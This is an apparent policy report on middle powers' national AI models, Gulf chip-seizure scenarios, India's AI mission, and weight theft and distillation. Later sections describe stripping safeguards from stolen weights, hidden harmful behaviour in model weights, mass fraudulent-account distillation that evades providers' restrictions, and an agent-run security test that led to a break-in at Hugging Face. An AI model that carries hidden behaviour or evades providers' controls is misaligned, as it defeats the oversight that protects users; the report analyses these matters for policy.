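Abu Dhabi began training large models before the chip agreements. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon family, and its Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Saudi Arabia's data authority developed ALLaM, an Arabic model that Humain later took over. The computing estimates in the table use the same method as for GigaChat.

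| Model | Date | Weights | Starting point | Training, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | From scratch | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| ALLaM 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | Meta's Llama 2 | Mostly Meta's |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | From scratch | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Mostly Alibaba's |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | 5 × 10²⁴ |

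TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, and on release the model led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. It answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was level with the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which was ten months older. GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent.

The later models are more efficient, but their training runs have hardly grown. Training Falcon 180B took perhaps a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4, while training K2-V2 took about a hundredth of that used for Grok 4. In December 2025, K2-V2 scored 46 points on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.

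Researchers at ETH Zurich found that K2 Think did worse than several open models of similar size, although its developers had said that it rivalled far larger models at mathematics. The researchers also found that about half the problems in one of the tests had been in its training data. Alibaba had done most of the model's training.

ALLaM is aimed at Arabic speakers, and Humain promotes its Arabic more than its general ability. Amwal reports that Humain Chat, the chatbot built on ALLaM, will also draw on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Gulf companies buy American models for work in which ability matters most. The Emirati oil company ADNOC already had its own 70-billion-weight model, but in November 2026 it agreed to use OpenAI's platform to plan drilling, production and sales, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

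K2-V2 came out within weeks of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which Sber trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rich state with legal access to American chips and a bank under sanctions were training models at nearly the same scale. The 35,000 chips covered by G42's licence could repeat K2-V2's training in about three days, even at a quarter of their top speed. Those chips had not arrived when MBZUAI trained the model, so the comparison is a little unfair. But nothing public suggests that Abu Dhabi intends to use them for a frontier model of its own, which would mean taking them away from paying customers.

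### What a Gulf state could seize

If relations with Washington broke down, a Gulf government might decide to use every chip on its soil. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions seizure as one possible response to a dispute, along with freezing payments and turning back to Chinese companies. The government could use chips that belong to G42 or Humain by ignoring the licence, but it would have to take over the buildings that house Microsoft's or Amazon's chips to use those.

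The next table shows what the UAE could train in 100 days at 35 per cent of the chips' top speed if the chips in each row were installed in one cluster, which is doubtful for Microsoft's chips.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's, if it has shipped all it may | 26,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ | A sixth |
| G42's licence of November 2025 | 88,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Half |
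| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 253,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | One and a half times |
| The full gigawatt, 2028 | 2 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | Twelve times |

The first phase alone could support a larger training run than any known from 2025. But if the leaders' largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, a frontier run in December 2026 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times what the seized cluster could do. The state could then match a frontier model of that month about twenty months later if catch-up progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three a year, or about eight months later if it cuts it by a factor of 16. Its team would also be attempting a run about 150 times as large as K2-V2's, without having managed one on that scale before.

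### How long the chips would keep running

The first problem would probably come from the American operators, who hold the administrator passwords and encryption keys and could wipe the disks and lock out the local staff with a few hours' warning. The state's engineers would then have to reinstall software on thousands of servers, some of which may accept only software signed by the manufacturer. If OpenAI were running its own models at the site, it would want to delete the weights first.

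After that, the machines should work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and existing software keeps running without updates. It would gradually fall behind on security fixes and new training methods, but that matters more over years than over a 100-day run. The secret licence conditions might require a way to disable the chips, but no official has said so.

Hardware failures would shrink the cluster slowly. Meta's chips and their memory caused about half of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 run. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 2 per cent of its chips in 100 days and 8 per cent in a year. Newer servers hold four chips in each tray, and if every fault destroyed a whole tray, the losses would be 9 per cent in 100 days and more than a quarter in a year. Both estimates are too high, because many faults need only a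 restart and engineers can take parts from broken servers. Pumps, switches and cables fail too, but a state with the Gulf's trading links could buy most of those elsewhere.

Russia's airlines offer a precedent. In 2022 they kept more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, after sanctions ended the leases. The manufacturers stopped supplying parts and support, yet many of the planes were still flying years later with parts from grounded aircraft and intermediaries. But Russia had thousands of its own mechanics and pilots.

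The Gulf depends more heavily on foreigners, who make up most of the UAE's workforce. An American engineer who stayed to help would risk prosecution at home. US export rules forbid anyone to service equipment they know was exported or used illegally. G42 could offer large bonuses to engineers from other countries, and it would need perhaps only a few hundred people. A single training run within the first year therefore looks technically possible, but a lasting program does not, because the state could not replace its chips with better ones.

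### What Washington could do in return

No agreement published so far sets out the penalties for seizure, so any prediction of the American response has to rely on other cases. The United States would almost certainly cancel the remaining licences, put G42 or Humain on its trade blacklist and cut off American models and cloud services. It cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models within three days of their release, over a much smaller matter.

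The United States could also freeze Emirati assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The UAE's ambassador in Washington says his country has already invested $1 trillion in the United States, Khaleej Times reports. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would be thirteen times the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Part of the money is in data centers. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX belongs to a consortium that bought Aligned, an American operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Alexander. The UAE's AI investments in the United States therefore give the American government more leverage than anything the United States has in Abu Dhabi.

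Both Gulf states also rely on American weapons to shoot down Iranian missiles. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Washington could pressure either state by delaying its next delivery of interceptors, so it would hardly need to threaten force.

### Leverage and dependence

A state that hosts data centers might still gain influence without seizing them. Chatham House describes the UAE as aligning with the United States from a position of strength, trading full independence for early access to chips and models. On this view, American companies that have invested billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi will lobby against cutting it off, and Washington will listen because it wants Emirati money and electricity. War on the Rocks calls Gulf data centers a tool of US power but warns that the leverage is fragile.

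Chatham House also gives the counterargument that a junior partner has little room to manoeuvre when the superpower changes its priorities. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* pointed out in June 2025 that China has few advanced chips to spare, so the UAE's alternatives are poor. The UAE has also given up some of its freedom to bargain, with its ambassador saying in May, "We are not hedging." G42 handed its Chinese investments to another Abu Dhabi fund, but Sheikh Tahnoun oversees that fund too, so the break with China may be less complete than it looks.

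CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* examines the comparison with oil, which is useful here mainly because it shows how AI chips differ. A nationalised oil field will produce for decades. Even so, when Iran took over its British-run oil industry in 1951, a boycott nearly stopped its exports for three years. AI chips lose more than a quarter of their value every year, by the estimate Cottier and colleagues used, and their owner needs the manufacturer's goodwill to buy the next generation.

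For now, the UAE depends on the United States more than it has leverage over it. The first phase of Stargate UAE would equal less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, and OpenAI could replace it with capacity elsewhere, though not quickly. At 5 gigawatts the UAE would matter much more, but chips arrive in batches, each with its own licence, so a government that expects another batch has a strong reason to comply with the terms. If Washington stopped deliveries and the government expected no more chips, that reason would disappear. A government that wanted one particular capability would then lose less by seizing the chips it had, especially if it had already moved its money out of the United States.

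## How India and other middle powers have fared with national models

India can buy American chips, unlike Russia and Iran. Its public program mainly supports Indian developers, while most of the Gulf's new data centers serve American developers. Since 2024, Indian teams have trained several language models from scratch, but the training runs were small, and the largest model scored well below the leading ones in independent tests. South Korea and France have more chips and more experienced companies, and their models are better but still behind the leading ones.

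### India's budget and shared chips

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), ₹4,563 crore is for computing and ₹1,971 crore for foundation models. The mission costs about $240 million a year, or 0.04 per cent of the central budget. A program one-tenth the size of Leicht's would cost fifty times as much, so India's results are weak evidence of what it could build if it spent heavily.

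Most of the chips the mission offers belong to cloud companies, which register them with it. Approved users rent them at a 40 per cent discount, and the government pays the cloud companies the difference, as Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar explains in Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The pool had more than 45,000 chips by June 2026, including many types slower than the H100, and Indian Defense News' *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates Indigenous AI Innovation* (2026) lists data centers in six cities. Even if the chips were all H100s in one building, they would make up about half of the cluster needed to match Grok 4 a year late at a factor of three.

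By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool could supply that much computing time in nine days. The figure probably leaves out the biggest model developers, since one of them, BharatGen, has 1,400 chips and could use 12 million chip-hours in a year. The average project received enough to run about 18 chips for three months, which suits a university group or a small company.

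### Sarvam

Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, built its 2025 model, Sarvam M, on Mistral Small, a French model. In February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch in India on the mission's chips. The larger, Sarvam 105B, has 106 billion weights and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens, according to *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*.

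Sarvam's training run used an estimated 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure for DeepSeek-R1 and about a quarter of that for Russia's GigaChat 3 Ultra. NVIDIA reports that Sarvam trained on at least 4,096 H100s. At a quarter of their top speed, those chips would need about nine days for the run, and renting them would cost less than $2 million. The estimate excludes experiments, synthetic data and the reinforcement learning that followed.

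On Sarvam's own tests, the model is level with open-weight models of similar size. But in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the larger model scores 18 on the company's Intelligence Index, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air from China's Z.ai, 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It solved 1.5 per cent of a set of hard command-line tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5 per cent. The Sarvam model also tended to guess rather than decline to answer, but it beat GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that involve using software tools.

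Sarvam's own figures also suggest a long lag. It reports a score of 45 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. Anthropic reported 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, sixteen months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two companies set up the test differently and many of the test's problems are faulty.

Sarvam 105B seems much stronger in Indian languages. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the model's answers with those of other models. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average. Sarvam designed this test, and Gemini may be a poor judge of a language such as Santali, but an advantage is plausible. The model also splits words in these languages into fewer tokens than other open models do, so it needs less computing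 to read or write each sentence.

In November 2026 Sarvam released an improved version, which it compares with a realistic rival, Google's Flash-Lite line of cheap, light models. The company is now preparing a model with a trillion weights, which Kumar expects to cost $150–200 million for data, computing and research, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026). That budget is reasonable for a follower, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spent a similar amount on research computing in a year. Kumar's promised date of February 2027 is less reasonable, because in October Sarvam was still assembling the cluster and he expected training to take three to four months after that.

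Most of this money will have to come from investors. The state's support for Sarvam is worth ₹246.72 crore, or about $29 million. In return the government was due to receive 1–2 per cent of the company, which was raising $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

### BharatGen and the smaller teams

BharatGen, a nonprofit group of laboratories at nine institutes led by IIT Bombay, received ₹1,058.82 crore (about $120 million) in September 2025. That is four times Sarvam's support, but BharatGen's largest language model so far, Param-2, is much smaller than Sarvam's. It has 17 billion weights and uses 2.4 billion at a time, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because BharatGen also builds speech and document models and had held the grant for less than a year when it described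 its progress in Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. It plans to build a model of 70–100 billion weights next and eventually one of a trillion.

The government has chosen 20 model proposals, and the smaller teams have begun to produce results. In November 2026 it unveiled EKA-1, a model with 26 billion weights that the startup Soket AI trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. If EKA-1 uses all its weights for every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Sarvam 105B's. Another startup, ZenteiQ, trained two models of 2 and 5 billion weights on chips in Google's cloud. A third developer, Chariot, introduced its Chariot-1 models on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

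Funding twenty proposals makes it more likely that one team will find a good method, but it also divides a small budget. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan criticize the state for backing selected companies without building the industry around them. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that many Indian researchers who publish important papers have left because India lacks the funding and laboratories. BharatGen's director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, also says people who can build such models are scarce.

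### What the Indian government wants from them

Officials mostly describe practical uses in health care, farming, education and public services in Indian languages. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said organisations could run the November models on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Sarvam's improved model fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card when compressed, so even a district hospital could keep a copy.

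Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that India measures its sovereignty in AI by how relevant its models are in use, and is not trying to match the frontier. India's AI mission also aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but has made less progress on that. The minister Jitin Prasada told parliament in August that India's AI computing relies on chips from abroad. An American ban on chip exports would leave India with its existing models and chips but stop it from assembling a larger cluster for the next model.

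### Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey

Most national programs adapt someone else's model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index of such programs, in which about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Brazil announced a plan in 2024 to spend R$23 billion, or about $4 billion, on AI by 2028. This is more than three times the budget of India's mission, but over half of it is for helping businesses use and develop AI. The plan also includes a supercomputer that would rank among the world's five fastest. The company Maritaca AI built the best-known Brazilian language models, the Sabiá series, by further training existing models on Portuguese text.

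In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat and the technology company GoTo lead Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Its 70-billion-parameter version, released in 2025, was built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2024, Indosat announced a $200 million AI center with Nvidia. Indonesia and Brazil now need American licenses for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule, which may delay their next clusters.

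Turkey has trained a model from scratch, but at a much smaller scale. In 2025 the software company VNGRS built Kumru, a Turkish model with 7.4 billion weights, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. This took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, one three-hundredth as much as DeepSeek-R1. Turkey also helped pay for MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer with 4,480 H100s, but the machine is in Barcelona and serves researchers from across Europe.

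### South Korea and France

South Korea runs its program as a competition, dropping teams as it proceeds. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to share chips, data and other support worth about ₩530 billion ($380 million), aiming to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Naver, the country's largest internet company, was eliminated in the first round in January 2026 because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule favours teams that can build every part themselves, but it removed one of South Korea's most experienced developers from the competition.

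LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion weights and took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, twice as much as Sarvam 105B. SK Telecom's has 519 billion weights. South Korea had eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and added four more in the first half of 2026, according to ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). No other middle power in this comparison has produced as many, though the list measures attention rather than quality. Nvidia has promised South Korean companies and the government more than 260,000 chips.

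France relies on one private company, Mistral. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, and borrowed $830 million in March 2026 for a data center with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer chips, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s. Its largest model of 2025, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion weights. The company now also sells computing capacity and runs other companies' models. According to Brookings, Mistral's size and direction hardly support a strategy of separate national efforts.

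The table uses the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in early 2026, when the best closed models scored about 57. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so these scores are not comparable with newer ones. The minimum lag is the time between the release of an older, higher-scoring open-weight model and the release of the national model. The older model is GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, for India and gpt-oss-120B, released a week later, for the other two.

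| State | Money | Chips | Largest model | Index score | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $380 million of state support, plus company spending | 260,000 promised by Nvidia | 519 billion weights, from scratch | 32 (K-EXAONE) | 5 months |
| France | €1.7 billion in shares and $830 million in debt (Mistral) | 13,800 ordered for one site | 675 billion weights, from scratch | 27 (Mistral Small 4) | 7 months |
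| India | $1.2 billion over five years | More than 45,000, shared | 106 billion weights, from scratch | 18 (Sarvam 105B) | 7 months |
| Brazil | $4 billion plan for all AI | Supercomputer planned | Sabiá, adapted; size not public | No comparable score | Unknown |
| Indonesia | $200 million AI center | Number not public | 70 billion weights, adapted | No comparable score | Unknown |
| Turkey | No comparable figure | Share of a machine in Spain | 7.4 billion weights, from scratch | No comparable score | Unknown |

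The true lags are longer, because neither of the older models was at the frontier when it came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same week as gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-5 was clearly stronger. India's lag is probably the longest of the three, since its model scored 9 to 14 points below the others.

The ranking roughly follows experience and computing power. LG and Mistral had trained several generations of models before Sarvam trained its first large one. Public money explains much less of the ranking, since India's mission is about three times the size of South Korea's competition, but large South Korean companies added their own money, while Sarvam was a startup.

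Japan may join this group. Noetra, a new Japanese company with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. It is building models for robots and factories, where Japanese companies have data that American laboratories lack. Brookings considers such models the most realistic opportunity for middle powers, though China is already strong in the field. Brookings adds that the US government could still restrict the chips.

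### Whether a follower helps when access is cut

The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 strengthened the case for national models in India and elsewhere. Leicht argues that it weakens the case, because a national developer that follows the leaders could neither observe nor distil models that Washington kept for itself. The leaders would meanwhile use those models to write code and run experiments, widening the gap. He therefore expects that a government that funds a follower would find it inadequate in the emergency that justified the spending.

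Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that a national champion that will never reach the frontier can fail slowly, while its government has a reason each year to wait longer. Governments may also make their own offices and companies use the champion's weaker product, which would harm the rest of the economy.

Yet he grants that a follower is useful for tasks that do not need frontier capability, and for sensitive data that a government would not send abroad. He even suggests that Mistral could serve as a joint fallback for European allies if they lost access to American models. He therefore agrees with defenders of national models on their most modest claim, that an always-available model is worth having for tasks where small differences in capability matter little. They disagree about how much more a follower can do.

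Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, written by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, makes the more ambitious case that middle powers should keep trying to get American models but also fund laboratories that improve on the best open-weight ones. The improved models would provide a fallback even in fields such as national security, where small differences between models matter. They would also give a government a better alternative when it bargains over access and price.

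The essay compares such laboratories to POSCO, the South Korean steel company. In 1969 the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The example shows that experts can underestimate what a country will learn by doing. But POSCO had help from Japanese steelmakers. Language models also go out of date much faster than steel, and what POSCO learned to make in the 1970s was still worth selling in the 1980s.

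The events of June 2026 are a weak test of either view. Foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models and Chinese open-weight ones. Each of these groups included better general models than Sarvam 105B, so an Indian company that lost Fable 5 had little reason to switch to Sarvam. A national model would matter only in a much wider cutoff, and even then a government could run any foreign weights it had already downloaded.

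In November 2026, Sarvam began selling access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba on chips in India. In *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*, Barik reports the company's claim that it processes more than 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Kumar says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day in total and imports most of them. Evidently, many customers who want an Indian supplier do not need an Indian model and are satisfied with control over the data and the machines.

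Sarvam's technical account also supports Leicht's point about copying. The company used a memory-saving design and a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published, and took ideas from a MiniMax method. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, Sarvam would have to discover more for itself, with far less computing power than those developers have.

The modest claim has better evidence. Kumar says that Sarvam's voice service handles 750 million minutes of speech a year, or about 1,400 conversations at any moment. A caller asking in Odia about a pension needs a system that understands the language and works reliably, and would hardly notice if it was poor at programming. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that adapting a foreign model can often meet those needs too, at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

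Worries about foreign models make training from scratch easier to justify. Features and Targets argues that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model's weights, and that nobody can yet reliably find it. A ministry might accept a Chinese model for translating leaflets but not for defending its networks. Foreign developers may also keep future models closed, as Alibaba had done with its two latest Qwen models when the essay appeared.

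A national program also trains people, though this benefit is hard to measure. Sarvam's adaptation of a Mistral model scored 8 on the Artificial Analysis index. Nine months later, a model Sarvam had trained itself scored 18. India's researchers now have experience that they could not have gained by downloading weights. That experience would be most valuable if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, provided India already had enough chips to use it.

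## Evidence on stolen model weights as a substitute for training

A state that cannot train a competitive model might try to steal one. With the weights of Grok 4, it would avoid the final training run, which would cost about $1.1 billion at rental prices, and the experiments that led up to it. No company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from smaller leaks and from distillation, or training on another model's answers.

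### What the weights give a thief

With enough chips and suitable software, a thief could run the model, adapt it, train away its safeguards and use it to help train other models. A company that sells access to a model can limit customers' queries, watch for abuse and hide most of the model's reasoning, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy.

A thief cannot tell from a model's weights which data the developer used, which experiments failed, or how to build the next version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of weights and of "algorithmic secrets" as separate problems. A state with plenty of chips would get more lasting value from the training methods, which it could reuse for each new model, while a state with few chips would gain more from the weights. The methods are probably harder to guard, because a single researcher may be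 able to remember a better training method, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

### How many copies 10,000 chips could run

The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, so this estimate uses Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 18 chips.

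Each task also needs memory for the text the model is working on, perhaps 10 gigabytes for a long programming job. Four servers with eight H100s each have 2.56 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and about 116 tasks at once. A state with 10,000 H100s could therefore run 312 copies and about 36,000 tasks. If each task needed 30 gigabytes, the number of tasks would fall to 12,000, and at 5 gigabytes it would rise to 72,000.

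To generate each token, the chips have to read nearly everything in their memory. An H100 can do that in about 24 milliseconds, which limits each task to 42 tokens a second. A more realistic speed is 20 tokens a second, or about 15 English words.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Copies | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, if it had smuggled chips in proportion to China's by GDP | 1,000 | 31 | 3,600 |
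| Russia's known supercomputers, before the October strikes | 1,600 | 50 | 5,800 |
| The example | 10,000 | 312 | 36,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.16 million | 36,000 | 4.2 million |

The rows for Russia and Colossus 2 are rough, because H100-equivalents measure a chip's speed and not its memory.

Even the smallest of these clusters could run more agents at once than the laboratories have described using together. In February 2026, Anthropic used 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI security test that led to the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. With 10,000 chips, a state would have plenty of capacity to search for software flaws or sort through intercepted messages. It would have much less for AI research, because the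 agents would need the same chips for their experiments.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for the security of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

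Anthropic announced a stronger security standard for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes state attackers that target the company specifically and sophisticated insiders, the latter an exclusion that Anthropic added shortly before the release. In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's assessment and gave level 5 security as an example of a safeguard that a company could not achieve alone. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but this does not show that Google meets that level.

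Outside reviewers have been harsher. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, interviewed laboratory insiders and former intelligence officials for a 2025 report and concluded that even the best American AI data centers were vulnerable to theft by China. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed that the leading company would be working towards level 3 and would be far from able to defend against states. Both are outsiders' judgements, and no laboratory appears to have published an independent audit placing it on RAND's scale.

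The known incidents are less serious than the theft of a frontier model would be. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In 2024 Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centers.

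Anthropic had several lapses of its own that spring. It accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and unpublished material about its Mythos model. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an outside contractor's access, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Using a model this way is very different from having a copy of its weights, because the company can end the access. But Mythos Preview was one of the most closely restricted models in the world, and the group that reportedly got in was not a foreign intelligence service.

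The public record probably understates how often model weights are stolen, because a government that stole them would have strong reason to keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

Russia has the strongest intelligence services of the three sanctioned states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including a complete software kit from a drone supplier. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte from one technology company, slightly less than the size of the compressed weights in the example. Neither victim was a frontier laboratory, which would presumably guard its weights far more closely than most companies guard their files.

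Attacks are also getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model in early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company for about £65 per attempt. The model never finished the whole attack, and its activity was fairly easy to detect.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, provides some of the benefits of stealing a model's weights without requiring access to them. DeepSeek published one of the clearest tests with R1 in January 2025. It trained two versions of the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model and tested them on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The version trained with extensive reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent of the problems, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, solved 73 per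 cent. R1 itself solved 80 per cent. Distillation therefore brought a much smaller model close to R1's performance in one subject, though DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the teacher would still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

Step-by-step reasoning, which R1's examples spelled out, seems much easier to pass on to another model than broad knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little factual accuracy.

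Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation greatly improved a student model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected. It also says that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from examples that hardly mention those subjects, and that the teacher model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has not published the data behind these claims, and it has a commercial interest in restrictions on distillation.

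### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), also from that month, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000.

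In September Anthropic published much larger figures. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
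| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals may overstate the amount of training data because part of the traffic was a way to serve customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. One request that DeepSeek passed on came from someone working with a Russian defence agency's data, who probably did not know that an American model was answering.

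The US government has made similar accusations. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign groups, mostly in China, to copy US AI models. He conceded that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)), though they can appear to match them at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publish a list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

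On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models, adding StepFun to a list that already included Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies said that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that Beijing tacitly encourages it but does not direct it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

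The timing of some details in the agencies' account needs explaining. CyberScoop's summary lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and a later model, but Grok 4 came out six months after R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). Fable 5 was publicly available for only about eighteen days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it could have contributed only to the last stage of training.

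China's government calls the claims "unfounded accusations" and says distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. It has also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the claims to hold back Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)). None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer Chinese state media in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

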